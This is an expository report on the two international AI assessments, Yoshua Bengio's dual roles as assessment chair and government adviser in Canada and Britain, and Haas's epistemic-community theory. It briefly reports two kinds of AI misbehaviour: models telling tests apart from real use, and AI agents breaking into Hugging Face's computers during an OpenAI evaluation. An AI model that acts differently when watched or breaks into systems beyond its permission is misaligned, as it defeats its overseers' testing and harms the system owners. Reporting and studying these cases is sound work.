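# Expert Networks and Dual Roles in International AI Assessment

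## The international AI assessments and the people who run them

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows, written for decision-makers such as ministers and diplomats. The experts weigh published work and note where researchers disagree, usually without running new experiments. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has done this for climate research since 1988. Artificial intelligence now has two international assessments. The International AI Safety Report (Safety Report) grew out of a summit that the British government hosted in 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel) is a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025.

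The reasoning behind both is that governments with different interests and values are more likely to act together if they start from the same picture of the facts. Experts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, made this case, citing climate change as a precedent. They credited the British-led effort with achieving a great deal quickly, but noted its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. By then the UN was moving toward a report of its own.

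Assessments reach governments through people as well as documents. An expert who chairs or helps to write an assessment may also advise a minister or help to draft rules. A person has a dual role if they hold one post in an assessment and another from which they can shape policy, funding or regulation. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, for example, is listed in the UN Panel's *Panel Members* as one of the 40 and also chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. The term does not imply anything improper. Each assessment also has a secretariat, whose staff organise the work, support the authors and deal with governments on the assessment's behalf.

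Both assessments work under a rule that the General Assembly phrased as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means the experts may inform a choice but not recommend one. In the second Safety Report, for instance, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that reliable safety testing before a model's release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. That finding is useful to a legislator weighing a law on testing, but the writers would have broken the rule if they had added that the law should pass.

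### The Safety Report

In November 2023 the UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries present agreed to support a report on the risks and capabilities of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems of the day. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, the founder of Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal, and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In its summit statement, the UK government promised that the report would summarise the best existing research and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Bengio later wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC had inspired the report's design.

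Bengio's team delivered an interim version at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Two shorter "Key Updates" followed that autumn. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. In a release for the International AI Safety Report (2026), the chair's office presented the edition as an input to India's AI Impact Summit later that month.

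The working rules come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which officials wrote for the first report. Under these rules, the chair makes the final decision on the report's scope and content, including the wording of the last version. He appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. He also chairs the meetings of the Expert Advisory Panel, through which governments comment on the drafts.

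Countries and international organisations nominate that panel's members. Under the 2024 rules, the panel was to meet at least twice for each report. The chair and the secretariat were to seek consensus among the members, and the chair decided if they could not find it. A member who still disagreed with a near-final draft could ask for a footnote or an appendix entry. A government could therefore record an objection through its nominee but could not veto any of the text.

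The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". It lists the nominators as 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. The countries include China but not the United States, which attended the Bletchley summit. The nominees vary widely in how close they are to government. Brazil chose a professor at the University of São Paulo, while Canada chose its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer. Panel members are also to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on membership.

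The secretariat is based in the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and was called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to recruit as writers and on making the text suitable for a policy audience. It also works with governments to form the Expert Advisory Panel, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The second edition credits fourteen people with this work, nine at the Institute and five at Mila.

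Mila works on the report under a contract with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the Institute. In a notice of April 2025, *International Resource* (2025), DSIT explained that it needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who would write the report. A month later it awarded Mila the £720,000 contract without a competition, according to its award notice, also titled *International Resource* (2025). So the British government pays for the report and employs most of its secretariat, while the institute that the chair founded employs the rest and pays the writers. Bengio and his co-writers state that the writing team had full discretion over the content. Nothing in the arrangement shows otherwise, but the writers' independence depends more on how the people involved behave than on the separation between the institutions.

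The chair's control over scope has affected what the report covers. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. For the 2026 edition, the team dropped these topics after what Bengio calls extensive consultation, and covered only "emerging risks", which are those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. One reason he gave was to complement the UN Panel, which has a broader remit.

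It is unclear whether there will be a third edition. When the first report appeared, the UK government (2025) announced that Bengio would continue as chair "for 2025" and that Britain would keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home. DSIT added that discussions at the UN and in the network of national AI safety institutes would inform that choice. Bengio then chaired the February 2026 edition as well. Mila's contract covers only the 2025/2026 report and had an estimated end date of 31 March 2026. No later edition, later chair or permanent home is mentioned in these documents. The March date applies to Mila's contract as a supplier, not to Bengio's appointment. He has already served beyond 2025, the only period the government gave for him, and may still be chair.

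### The UN Panel

The UN Panel has a firmer legal basis. A temporary advisory body convened by the UN Secretary-General in 2023 proposed it, governments endorsed the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly set it up by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025, A/RES/79/325), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. They must produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, and may add thematic briefs when they see a need.

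The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties where the Panel presents its yearly report. The co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views.

No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep disclosing them. An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN Panel's *FAQ*. The UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed all of them in February 2026. The IISD,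 a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reported that their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

The 40 members chosen by the UN, 19 women and 21 men, come from 37 countries. Most are academics, but some work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quoted a US representative who complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members and said the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies open to authoritarian influence.

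At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. It gives Bengio less authority than he has at the Safety Report, where he picks the writers and settles the wording. The General Assembly picked the Panel's members, and the resolution mentions the co-chairs only in connection with their election and their exchanges with the Assembly. It does not give them the final say over content, though the Panel may have given them further powers in its own working rules.

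Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates the secretariat with the UN's digital office, and ITU and UNESCO contribute staff. The Panel describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and says it handles logistics and administration, and gives substantive support when the members ask for it. According to the Panel, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The Panel is only months old, so there is little practice yet to check these assurances against.

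The members published their first report, the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than four months after that first meeting. It covers seven domains, including the state of AI science, economic and security effects, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. According to Mila, the co-chairs offered no policy recommendations because they wanted to keep the work strictly evidence-based and out of politics, and the members judged the evidence on AI's macroeconomic effects and environmental footprint too uneven for firm conclusions. The report went to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the next report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

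The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, in an advance unedited version, as heads of government gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief examines an incident from that summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. In the accompanying release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long linked to a loss of human control had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

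The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference during a 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, more than a year before the current members' terms end.

### Yoshua Bengio's posts

A few people serve both assessments. The computer scientists Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany were senior advisers to the second Safety Report and are members of the UN Panel. Bengio has led both assessments and also advises a national government. The Government of Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* page lists him as chair of that group, which advises the innovation minister and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government's *Member biographies* also lists him as a member of Canada's wider Advisory Council on AI. *Montreal's Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI*, published by The Logic in November 2023, described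 him as the council's co-chair, but the government named two other people to that position when it refreshed the council in early 2025.

The Canadian pages still give Bengio's title at Mila as scientific director, which his own office had changed to scientific adviser by October 2025, so they are better evidence that he took up the Canadian posts than that he still holds them. The British and Canadian governments also describe him as a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, a separate group that advises the Secretary-General across all the sciences, though both accounts are second-hand. Outside government, he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to research safer kinds of AI.

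| Post | Who appointed him | Dates | Appointing body's own page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, Safety Report | UK government | From November 2023; most recent edition February 2026 | UK government |
| Chair, Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | Canada's innovation minister | Group launched February 2025; members serve renewable two-year terms | Government of Canada |
| Member, Advisory Council on AI | Government of Canada | No start date given | Government of Canada |
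| Member, UN Panel | UN General Assembly | From February 2026, for three years | UN Panel |
| Co-chair, UN Panel | The Panel's 40 members | From 3 March 2026 | UN Panel |

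## How people carry findings where documents do not

An expert who helped write an assessment can do things for a minister that the published text cannot. Political scientists have studied this kind of influence for decades, mostly in negotiations over the environment, trade and nuclear weapons. Their main concept for it is the epistemic community. John Ruggie used the term in 1975 for people who share a broad way of seeing the world, and Peter Haas later narrowed it to a specific group of experts with a policy aim.

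### Haas's definition

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal International Organization, defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who also have an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. The members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They share four things:

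- **Values:** principled beliefs that give them a reason to act together.
- **Causal beliefs:** an analysis of what produces the problem, from which they work out how different policies would affect it.
- **Tests of validity:** criteria, set within the group, for deciding what counts as knowledge in their field.
- **A policy enterprise:** common practices directed at a set of problems, presumably because the members think that human welfare will improve as a result.

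Members can still argue fiercely, and Haas expected such arguments to refine their ideas. He also warned that experts who agree can still be wrong. His theory concerns how much influence they have, not whether they are correct.

Haas used causal beliefs and values to separate epistemic communities from other groups that take part in making policy:

| Group | Shared causal beliefs | Shared values |
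|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes |
| Interest group or social movement | No | Yes |
| Discipline or profession | Yes | No |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No |

Haas illustrated the difference between experts and lobbies with the negotiations over whaling. M. J. Peterson, writing in the same issue, distinguished the scientists who studied whales from the managers of the whaling industry, an economic interest group, and from the environmentalists, a lobbying coalition. According to Haas, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new facts undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would keep pressing its case.

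That standard is demanding, and Haas himself gives a reason to doubt that people always meet it. He observes that ties among members strengthen each person's commitment and discourage anyone from recanting shared beliefs. An expert with close colleagues and a public position may therefore find it hard to withdraw.

A profession differs from an epistemic community in that its members share methods and much of their knowledge, but not a policy aim. Haas pointed out that economists as a whole form a profession, while a subgroup such as the Keynesians could form an epistemic community if they worked together on projects that reflected their views. By the same reasoning, computer scientists are a profession, and those who agree on how advanced AI could cause severe harm and want governments to prevent it might be an epistemic community.

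According to the theory of influence, officials facing an unfamiliar problem turn to specialists when they are uncertain what will happen or even where their country's interests lie. The specialists offer an interpretation that reflects their wider outlook. If some of them then take posts in ministries, secretariats or advisory bodies, their way of seeing the problem can remain in use long after the original crisis.

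### What a person can add, and how it can distort

Haas wrote that ideas "would be sterile without carriers", the people who take them into institutions. He studied whether such people changed policy, but did not measure whether findings changed as they passed from expert to official. The claim that findings may be distorted therefore rests on reasoning about how advice works, though some of his observations support it.

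The second Safety Report finds that reliable pre-release testing has become harder, and a minister might have to decide whether a bill should require such tests.

The minister needs to know what the finding means for this bill, which the report could not address because it was written for many governments. One of its authors, advising the minister in person, could explain that tests may still catch some dangerous capabilities but that a regulator can learn less from a pass than before. The danger is that this author may, without saying anything false, dwell on what tests catch if they favour the bill or on what tests miss if they oppose it. Haas saw that experts can go further and narrow the choice itself by telling officials which options are not viable. He quoted the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

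A conversation also allows follow-up questions. The minister can ask how often models behave differently when tested, or whether government testers would do better than the company's own. The expert can notice and correct a misunderstanding. This matters because people tend to fit new information into frameworks they already have and overlook what does not fit, as Haas reports from research in psychology.

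But the answers may sound more certain as people repeat them. An expert might tell a minister that some models behave differently in some tests. The minister might then tell a colleague that models can cheat on tests, and the colleague might tell the cabinet that testing does not work. Nobody would have lied, but the minister and the colleague would each have dropped a qualification. Officials have a motive to do this because they must choose one course of action. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) add in a United Nations University policy brief, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, that institutions have often rewarded certainty and discouraged open communication of risks. An adviser who keeps qualifying their answers may not be invited back.

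Some of the most useful things an expert knows are not in print. A researcher may have seen early results from a colleague's laboratory or have a sense of which published papers will not hold up. Because AI moves quickly, this knowledge can be more current than any report, but it is also harder to check. A minister may not be able to tell which of the expert's statements went through the assessment's review and which are one person's hunch, and may treat both as having the assessment's authority. The problem grows when the conversation moves beyond the expert's field. Haas cites an argument by the physicist Alvin Weinberg that the influence of scientific specialists often extends beyond the areas in which they trained. A computer scientist whom a minister consults about testing may well end up answering questions about jobs.

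Experts have more direct influence when they are in the room as officials draft a text. If a lawyer proposes a definition that would miss the most capable models, an expert who is present can object and suggest other words. Haas found that epistemic communities gain influence by occupying "niches in advisory and regulatory bodies", and he advised researchers to look for their members among the names that recur on delegation lists and among the people who write background papers or brief diplomats. Distortion can arise at this step because an expert's preference can enter the text as if it were a technical necessity. For instance, choosing a threshold for which models a law covers takes knowledge of AI and a judgement about how much burden to put on companies, but later readers of the law see only the number.

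Finally, people lend their own credibility to the findings they explain. Most ministers cannot assess a paper on model testing, so they assess the person who explains it. Haas thought that training, prestige and a reputation for expertise gave members of an epistemic community access to politics. He also quoted the sociologist Wolfgang Schluchter, who argued that the trust experts show in one another persuades outsiders to value specialised knowledge. This trust saves time and is often deserved, but it can also replace scrutiny, so that an official accepts a trusted adviser's mistake as readily as a sound finding.

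Written assessments can be distorted too. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and Velasco and colleagues note that government involvement may shape what the summary emphasises or softens. But anyone can compare the summary with the chapters behind it, whereas a private briefing may leave nothing to compare unless somebody takes and publishes a record.

### The Mediterranean and ozone studies

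Showing that experts changed a policy is harder than showing that they were present. Haas proposed that researchers identify a community's members, establish what they believed, trace what they did, and then look for plausible outcomes that their influence prevented. Researchers should also test other explanations, compare countries where the community was active with those where it was not, and study the years before and after its involvement.

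His first major case was the Mediterranean Action Plan, a mid-1970s joint effort by coastal states to protect the sea from pollution. In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), a study of this one agreement, he asked why governments complied with it. He concluded that the plan had empowered a group of experts, who then redirected their governments toward new objectives. The experts worked as a coalition across borders and helped bring national policies closer together.

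The experts gained much of their power after governments had already agreed to cooperate, so their influence was partly a product of the agreement it helped to sustain. Changing policy also does not necessarily clean up a sea. Frantzi, in *International environmental regime effectiveness*, describes the plan's effectiveness as ambiguous and dependent on the viewpoint from which it is judged. A study can therefore support Haas on the influence of experts and leave open how much good that influence did.

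The better-known case is that of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas traced how a network of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers pushed for limits on CFCs. Its members gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both develop policies. Haas credited them with influencing how early the rules came and how strict they were, through methods that ranged from persuading individuals to taking over decision-making channels.

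A chart based on his account, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, names members including the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, Robert Watson of NASA, and Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey. It also names two senior US State Department officials, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. Including officials makes sense if the aim is to describe how the network operated, but it weakens the case as a test of the scientists' influence, because some of the people they were supposed to influence were already members.

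Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, offers a rival explanation. He argues that ozone depletion was easier to solve with technology than many environmental problems, which gave companies a central role. He sees some truth in the usual story that governments forced industry to innovate, but considers it incomplete. His account overlaps with that of Haas, who also described experts advising manufacturers. But unlike Haas's, it suggests that the scientists' persuasion would probably have achieved less if no company had been able to make a substitute.

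Edward Parson's history of the ozone regime, which draws on interviews and archives, covers what happened after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The parties set up technology panels to judge which uses of ozone-depleting chemicals industry could give up, and how soon. Most panel members came from the industries concerned, because engineers who worked with the chemicals were the ones who knew whether a substitute performed well in practice. Parson treats the panels' advice as a major reason governments could repeatedly tighten the treaty.

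In his case, a panel limited to academics would have missed much of what engineers know about a cooling system or a cleaning process, because that knowledge may never appear in a journal. The risk is that members protect their employers' products. With several firms represented, one engineer could contradict another's claim that a change was impossible. This offers some protection if the firms compete, but much less if they all want delay. Haas's volume also contains some evidence that employees do not simply follow their employer's interest. Atmospheric scientists at one company held to their scientific beliefs even though these conflicted with its immediate economic needs.

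### Objections to the theory

Critics argue that officials choose the experts who suit them. If a minister has already settled on a policy and then looks for a scientist to endorse it, the scientist's advice doesn't explain the policy. Haas acknowledged a body of political research that presumes leaders defer to technical advice only when it helps them reach goals they already had. He added that officials may want experts partly to have someone to share the blame with if a policy fails.

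He replied that advisers do not always stay within the role they were given. Leaders who are unsure which course serves their interests may defer to specialists, and experts whom a government calls in for political reasons sometimes move it toward goals it had not intended. Adler (1992), writing on nuclear arms control in the same special issue, made politicians' selection among experts' ideas part of the theory. In his account, experts developed new ideas, the US government used some of them as the basis for talks with the Soviet Union, and the treaty regime limiting anti-ballistic missiles grew out of them.

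This counters the claim that experts never matter, though it does not show how often they change officials' decisions. In AI assessments, a government that wants a favorable reading of the UN Panel's work can invite whichever of the 40 members has the emphasis it prefers. Adler also found that the arms control community was a collection of factions with some common ground, so officials may have a wide choice even within a group that looks united from outside.

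A second criticism is that experts gain influence only when governments are uncertain. Haas largely agrees, since his theory begins with uncertainty. He reports that in earlier studies, contacts between officials of different countries weakened as an issue became politically prominent. G. John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, also in the 1992 issue, found that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights. Research on scientists in American policymaking had likewise found that their influence was slight and temporary at best.

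The reply is that a brief period of uncertainty can have long effects. When governments regulate something for the first time, they often lack settled views, and the choices they make then tend to shape later ones. Experts who gained official posts during that period may keep them. AI fits the theory awkwardly because governments' uncertainty about it should help experts, while its political prominence should limit them, as the US refusal to cede authority over AI to international bodies suggests. Haas's framework gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

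Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the concept of epistemic communities had not evolved much since the original volume and that most research looked narrowly at groups of scientists in single cases. Single cases can show how influence works, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, especially if researchers pick negotiations in which the experts succeeded. Haas, in *The Enduring Relevance of International Regimes*, later wrote that comparative research in the 1990s had found a powerful role for epistemic communities in several fields. This partly answers the objection, though he was assessing the record of his own concept.

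### Applications to AI

Ahmed and colleagues applied the concept to the AI safety community in a 2024 ethnography. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for researchers, summarises their findings. They observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and concluded that the people involved had formed an epistemic community. Its roots lay particularly in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

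According to this summary, close networks and a shared jargon helped the community gain influence. The ethnographers also noted that members relied heavily on trust and reputation, that a relatively small group had disproportionate influence over policy, and that the community risked becoming an "epistemic monoculture", with too little variety in how its members think. Selective emphasis would be hard to spot from inside such a community, because colleagues would tend to leave out the same things. But observing how a community holds together does not show that it changed any particular government's decision. To show that, researchers would need the comparisons across countries and over time that Haas recommended.

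Participants in a workshop described in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credited the AI safety community with recent successes in governance, including the growing number of national safety institutes and the recurring summits. They attributed these successes to structured evaluations that produce numerical results and to practical proposals that fit into existing regulation. If they are right, the form of the advice mattered as well as the people who gave it. However, these are the reflections of interested observers, and they do not separate the community's influence from other causes, such as public alarm at the speed of AI progress or governments' wish for a domestic AI industry.

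The Safety Report does not fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community well. Its writers have recognised expertise and work to common standards of evidence, but they set out disagreements about causes, and because the report may not recommend policies, they have no common policy aim as a body. But the definition concerns people, so an individual writer may belong to an epistemic community outside the report. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), lists writers from universities and from Apollo Research and SaferAI, two organisations that specialise in AI safety. These affiliations do not show which policies the writers favour, so placing any of them in such a community would require evidence from their publications, testimony and speeches.

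Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wanted the UN to create epistemic communities deliberately. Their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written while governments were still negotiating the Panel's design, recommended four working groups of 15 to 20 experts. They argued that these groups would help build such communities on AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its uses in sustainable development.

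The proposal also included rules to limit the influence of outside interests. The central committee, which would draft the annual report, would exclude anyone who currently worked for a government or a company, or who earned significant income from consulting for either. Former employees could serve. Each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties, and a separate council of companies would comment on drafts. The proposal's rationale for involving industry was that people who work there have unmatched information about what AI systems can do.

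Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise between independence and inside knowledge. Company engineers could have told a working group things that no journal had published, as their counterparts did on the ozone panels, but people without company ties would have written the main report. The UN did not adopt this exclusion, and company employees sit on the Panel.

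## Assessment authors as government advisers and safety institute board members

Several people who work on the two assessments also advise governments, the kind of position from which Haas expected experts to gain influence. Their appointments are fairly easy to document because ministries usually announce them. Any influence they had usually has to be inferred, and the inference is strongest if an expert gave advice before officials had settled on a policy and the officials then changed direction.

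### Three kinds of seat

An adviser to a minister can comment on laws and strategies, sometimes before the public sees them, but the minister is free to ignore the advice.

An adviser to a national AI safety institute may influence an assessment more slowly. The institute's priorities affect which studies researchers carry out, and a later assessment can review only the studies that exist. If advisers persuaded an institute to fund research on loss of control instead of jobs, the next edition of an assessment would have more evidence about loss of control. That evidence could be sound, but the balance of topics would partly reflect the advisers' recommendations.

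Government nominees can report the assessment's findings to their governments, as any adviser can. Because they take part in the assessment, they can also bring their governments' concerns to the people writing the text.

| Kind of seat | What the holder can do | Limit on the holder's power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to a minister | Comment on laws and strategy | The minister decides | Member of Canada's Advisory Council on AI |
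| Adviser to a safety institute | Suggest research priorities | The institute's managers decide | Board member, Alignment Project (UK) |
| Government nominee in an assessment | Comment on drafts and ask for a footnote | The chair decides | Member of the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel |

Bengio's main Canadian post combines two of these roles. The British boards are advisory, and their members do not run the institute.

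### Canada

Bengio advised the Canadian government years before he led an international assessment. The Government of Canada (2019) made him co-chair of its new Advisory Council on AI with Foteini Agrafioti, the chief science officer of the Royal Bank of Canada. The council was to advise on Canada's strengths in AI and support the country's work in forums such as the G7 and the OECD.

The fullest record of his activity in that period concerns Bill C-27. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister the council advised, introduced the bill in June 2022. It contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have placed duties on anyone developing or deploying "high-impact" AI systems. Businesses complained that the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, while digital-rights groups thought it too narrow.

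In April 2023, Champagne called an "emergency meeting" of the council in Montreal, according to *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa’s proposed AI law* (Hemmadi, 2023). A Mila executive wrote in an email that the minister had asked the council to support the bill, which opposition parties were delaying. Four days after the meeting, researchers and company executives published an open letter urging MPs to back AIDA. Mila had circulated the letter, and Bengio was one of its 78 signatories.

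If the email is accurate, the minister was trying to influence his advisers at least as much as they were trying to influence him. He already wanted the bill and needed help to get it through. He also shared news reports about Bengio's fears when he called on MPs to move forward. Critics of Haas would see this as an official using experts to support a policy he had already chosen. But Bengio had his own reasons for wanting regulation. A month earlier, he had signed a separate letter calling on laboratories to pause training more powerful AI systems for at least six months.

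The council was divided. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a council member, had seen Mila's letter but not signed it. She told Hemmadi that the government had put AIDA forward without consultation, and objected that the minister who promoted AI would also enforce the law. If she was right about the consultation, the council probably contributed little to the original bill, even though Bengio had co-chaired the council for about three years by then.

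Bengio acquired his dual role in November 2023, when the UK commissioned him to chair the Safety Report. Champagne cited the choice as an example of Canada's leading role in AI governance, The Logic reported. In an interview that same week, Bengio supported creating a Canadian AI safety institute and repeated his call for a licensing regime for advanced models, according to The Logic's *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*. Canada launched such an institute a year later, but the published sequence of events does not show that Bengio prompted the decision. Champagne had said the day before the interview that he was considering an institute, and Britain and the United States had just announced theirs. Bengio may have pressed the idea on Champagne in private before then.

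Bengio testified about the bill on 5 February 2024, three months after becoming chair of the Safety Report. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 108* (2024) records him supporting AIDA "broadly" and asking MPs to strengthen it. He wanted developers of the most capable systems to register them with the government as soon as the law passed, and suggested using the American threshold for computing power to determine which systems had to be registered. He also wanted these developers to demonstrate a system's safety before they finished training it, and the law to include threats to national security among its high-impact categories. He argued that an imperfect law that regulators could adapt later was better than no law.

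It is hard to tell from the transcript in what capacity Bengio was speaking. The committee listed him under his Mila title, while two of the other three witnesses appeared as individuals. In his opening statement, he told MPs that he co-chaired the government's advisory council and mentioned his work with a UN advisory board and a British taskforce. He did not mention that he was chairing the Safety Report, so MPs who relied on that statement alone would not have known that the chair of an assessment was supporting the bill.

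Elissa Strome, who ran Canada's national AI research strategy and sat on the council, told the same hearing that the council had discussed Bill C-27. Her remark does not show what the members advised. The council published some of its work. In another exchange, available on openparliament.ca, an MP questioned Bengio as co-chair about the council's annual report.

The AI law failed. The Logic reported that Evan Solomon, who later became minister for AI, planned new privacy legislation but would not revive the AI law wholesale. The failure shows that an adviser can have access, public standing and a minister on his side and still not get the law he wants. It is a poor test of Bengio's influence on Champagne, because Champagne had wanted the bill all along.

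In early 2025 the government gave its main advisory council two new co-chairs from business, Diane Gutiw of CGI and Olivier Blais of Moov AI. It also announced a separate Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, chaired by Bengio, in *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2025). *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies* (Hemmadi, 2025) described a government that wanted to push both the adoption and the regulation of AI. Bengio stayed on the main council, where the Government of Canada lists him as chair of the working group on responsible and safe AI. It is hard to say whether the changes increased his influence, because he gained a group devoted to the subject he cares about most but no longer helped to lead the council that advises on AI more generally.

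Under the Government of Canada's published terms of reference for the safety group, the minister appoints the members and picks the chair from among them. The group should meet every six to eight weeks, and its mandate covers new research, emerging risks and the priorities of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The chair's duties include meeting regularly with the group's secretariat or with the deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant, so Bengio, as chair, has a right to more access than the other members.

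The department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), has considerable control over the group. It provides the secretariat, may direct the group's programme of work, and must approve any report before publication. It also writes summaries of the meetings and decides whether to publish them. A published report could therefore be more cautious than what the advisers said in meetings. It would also reflect the views of members other than Bengio, who include Jeff Clune, a senior research adviser at Google DeepMind; David Duvenaud, who led a team at Anthropic; and Deborah Raji, who studies how design choices in AI affect consumer protection and discrimination.

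The safety institute's priorities are especially hard to attribute to Bengio's advice because the institute also had the Safety Report itself. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, named the report as the initial roadmap for the institute's research programme. It added that a research council would guide the programme, with representatives from bodies including the three national AI institutes, one of which is Mila. Both the roadmap and the plan for the council were in place before the government launched Bengio's advisory group. The report is therefore a better explanation of the programme's first priorities than anything he said as the group's chair. Only a record of the group's discussions could show whether later priorities came from the report or from his advice.

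Mark Schaan, an associate deputy minister, told MPs that Bengio sat on the council's subcommittee for safe and responsible AI and that the government had a "good relationship" with LawZero, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

But the government also has other advisers on AI. ISED lists a strategy task force, which finished its work after Canada launched a new AI strategy in June 2026. It also lists a National Council on AI, which Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 2 October 2026. The council will advise on making AI safer and on spreading its use, so its work overlaps with that of Bengio's group. ISED presents it as an addition to the older bodies.

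### Britain

Bengio's first documented seat on a British government board also came before the Safety Report. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a team inside DSIT that became the AI Safety Institute later that year, named him to its expert advisory board. The board included AI researchers and security officials, among them the deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also one of the prime minister's two representatives for the Bletchley summit.

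Less than two months later, the British government chose Bengio to chair the report. People planning the summit already knew him through the board, which may have contributed to his selection. But he was also one of the most prominent researchers in the field, so the government could easily have found him without it. The Frontier AI Taskforce listed the board's members but did not describe any advice they had given, so any effect Bengio had on its work is a guess.

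His second British seat has more to do with steering research. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, known as alignment. Bengio was one of seven advisory board members named in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund has grown from more than £15 million to over £27 million and offers grants of up to £1 million, sometimes more. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Bengio chairs the group that advises the Canadian institute on its priorities, and he also advises this British fund that the institute supports.

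The AI Security Institute says the board's advisers "will guide the direction and research focus" of the project. Schmidt Sciences, a charitable funder of the project that has also supported Bengio's research, wrote that they would guide its strategy and vision. Taken at face value, these descriptions suggest that the advisers have real influence over which problems researchers get money to study.

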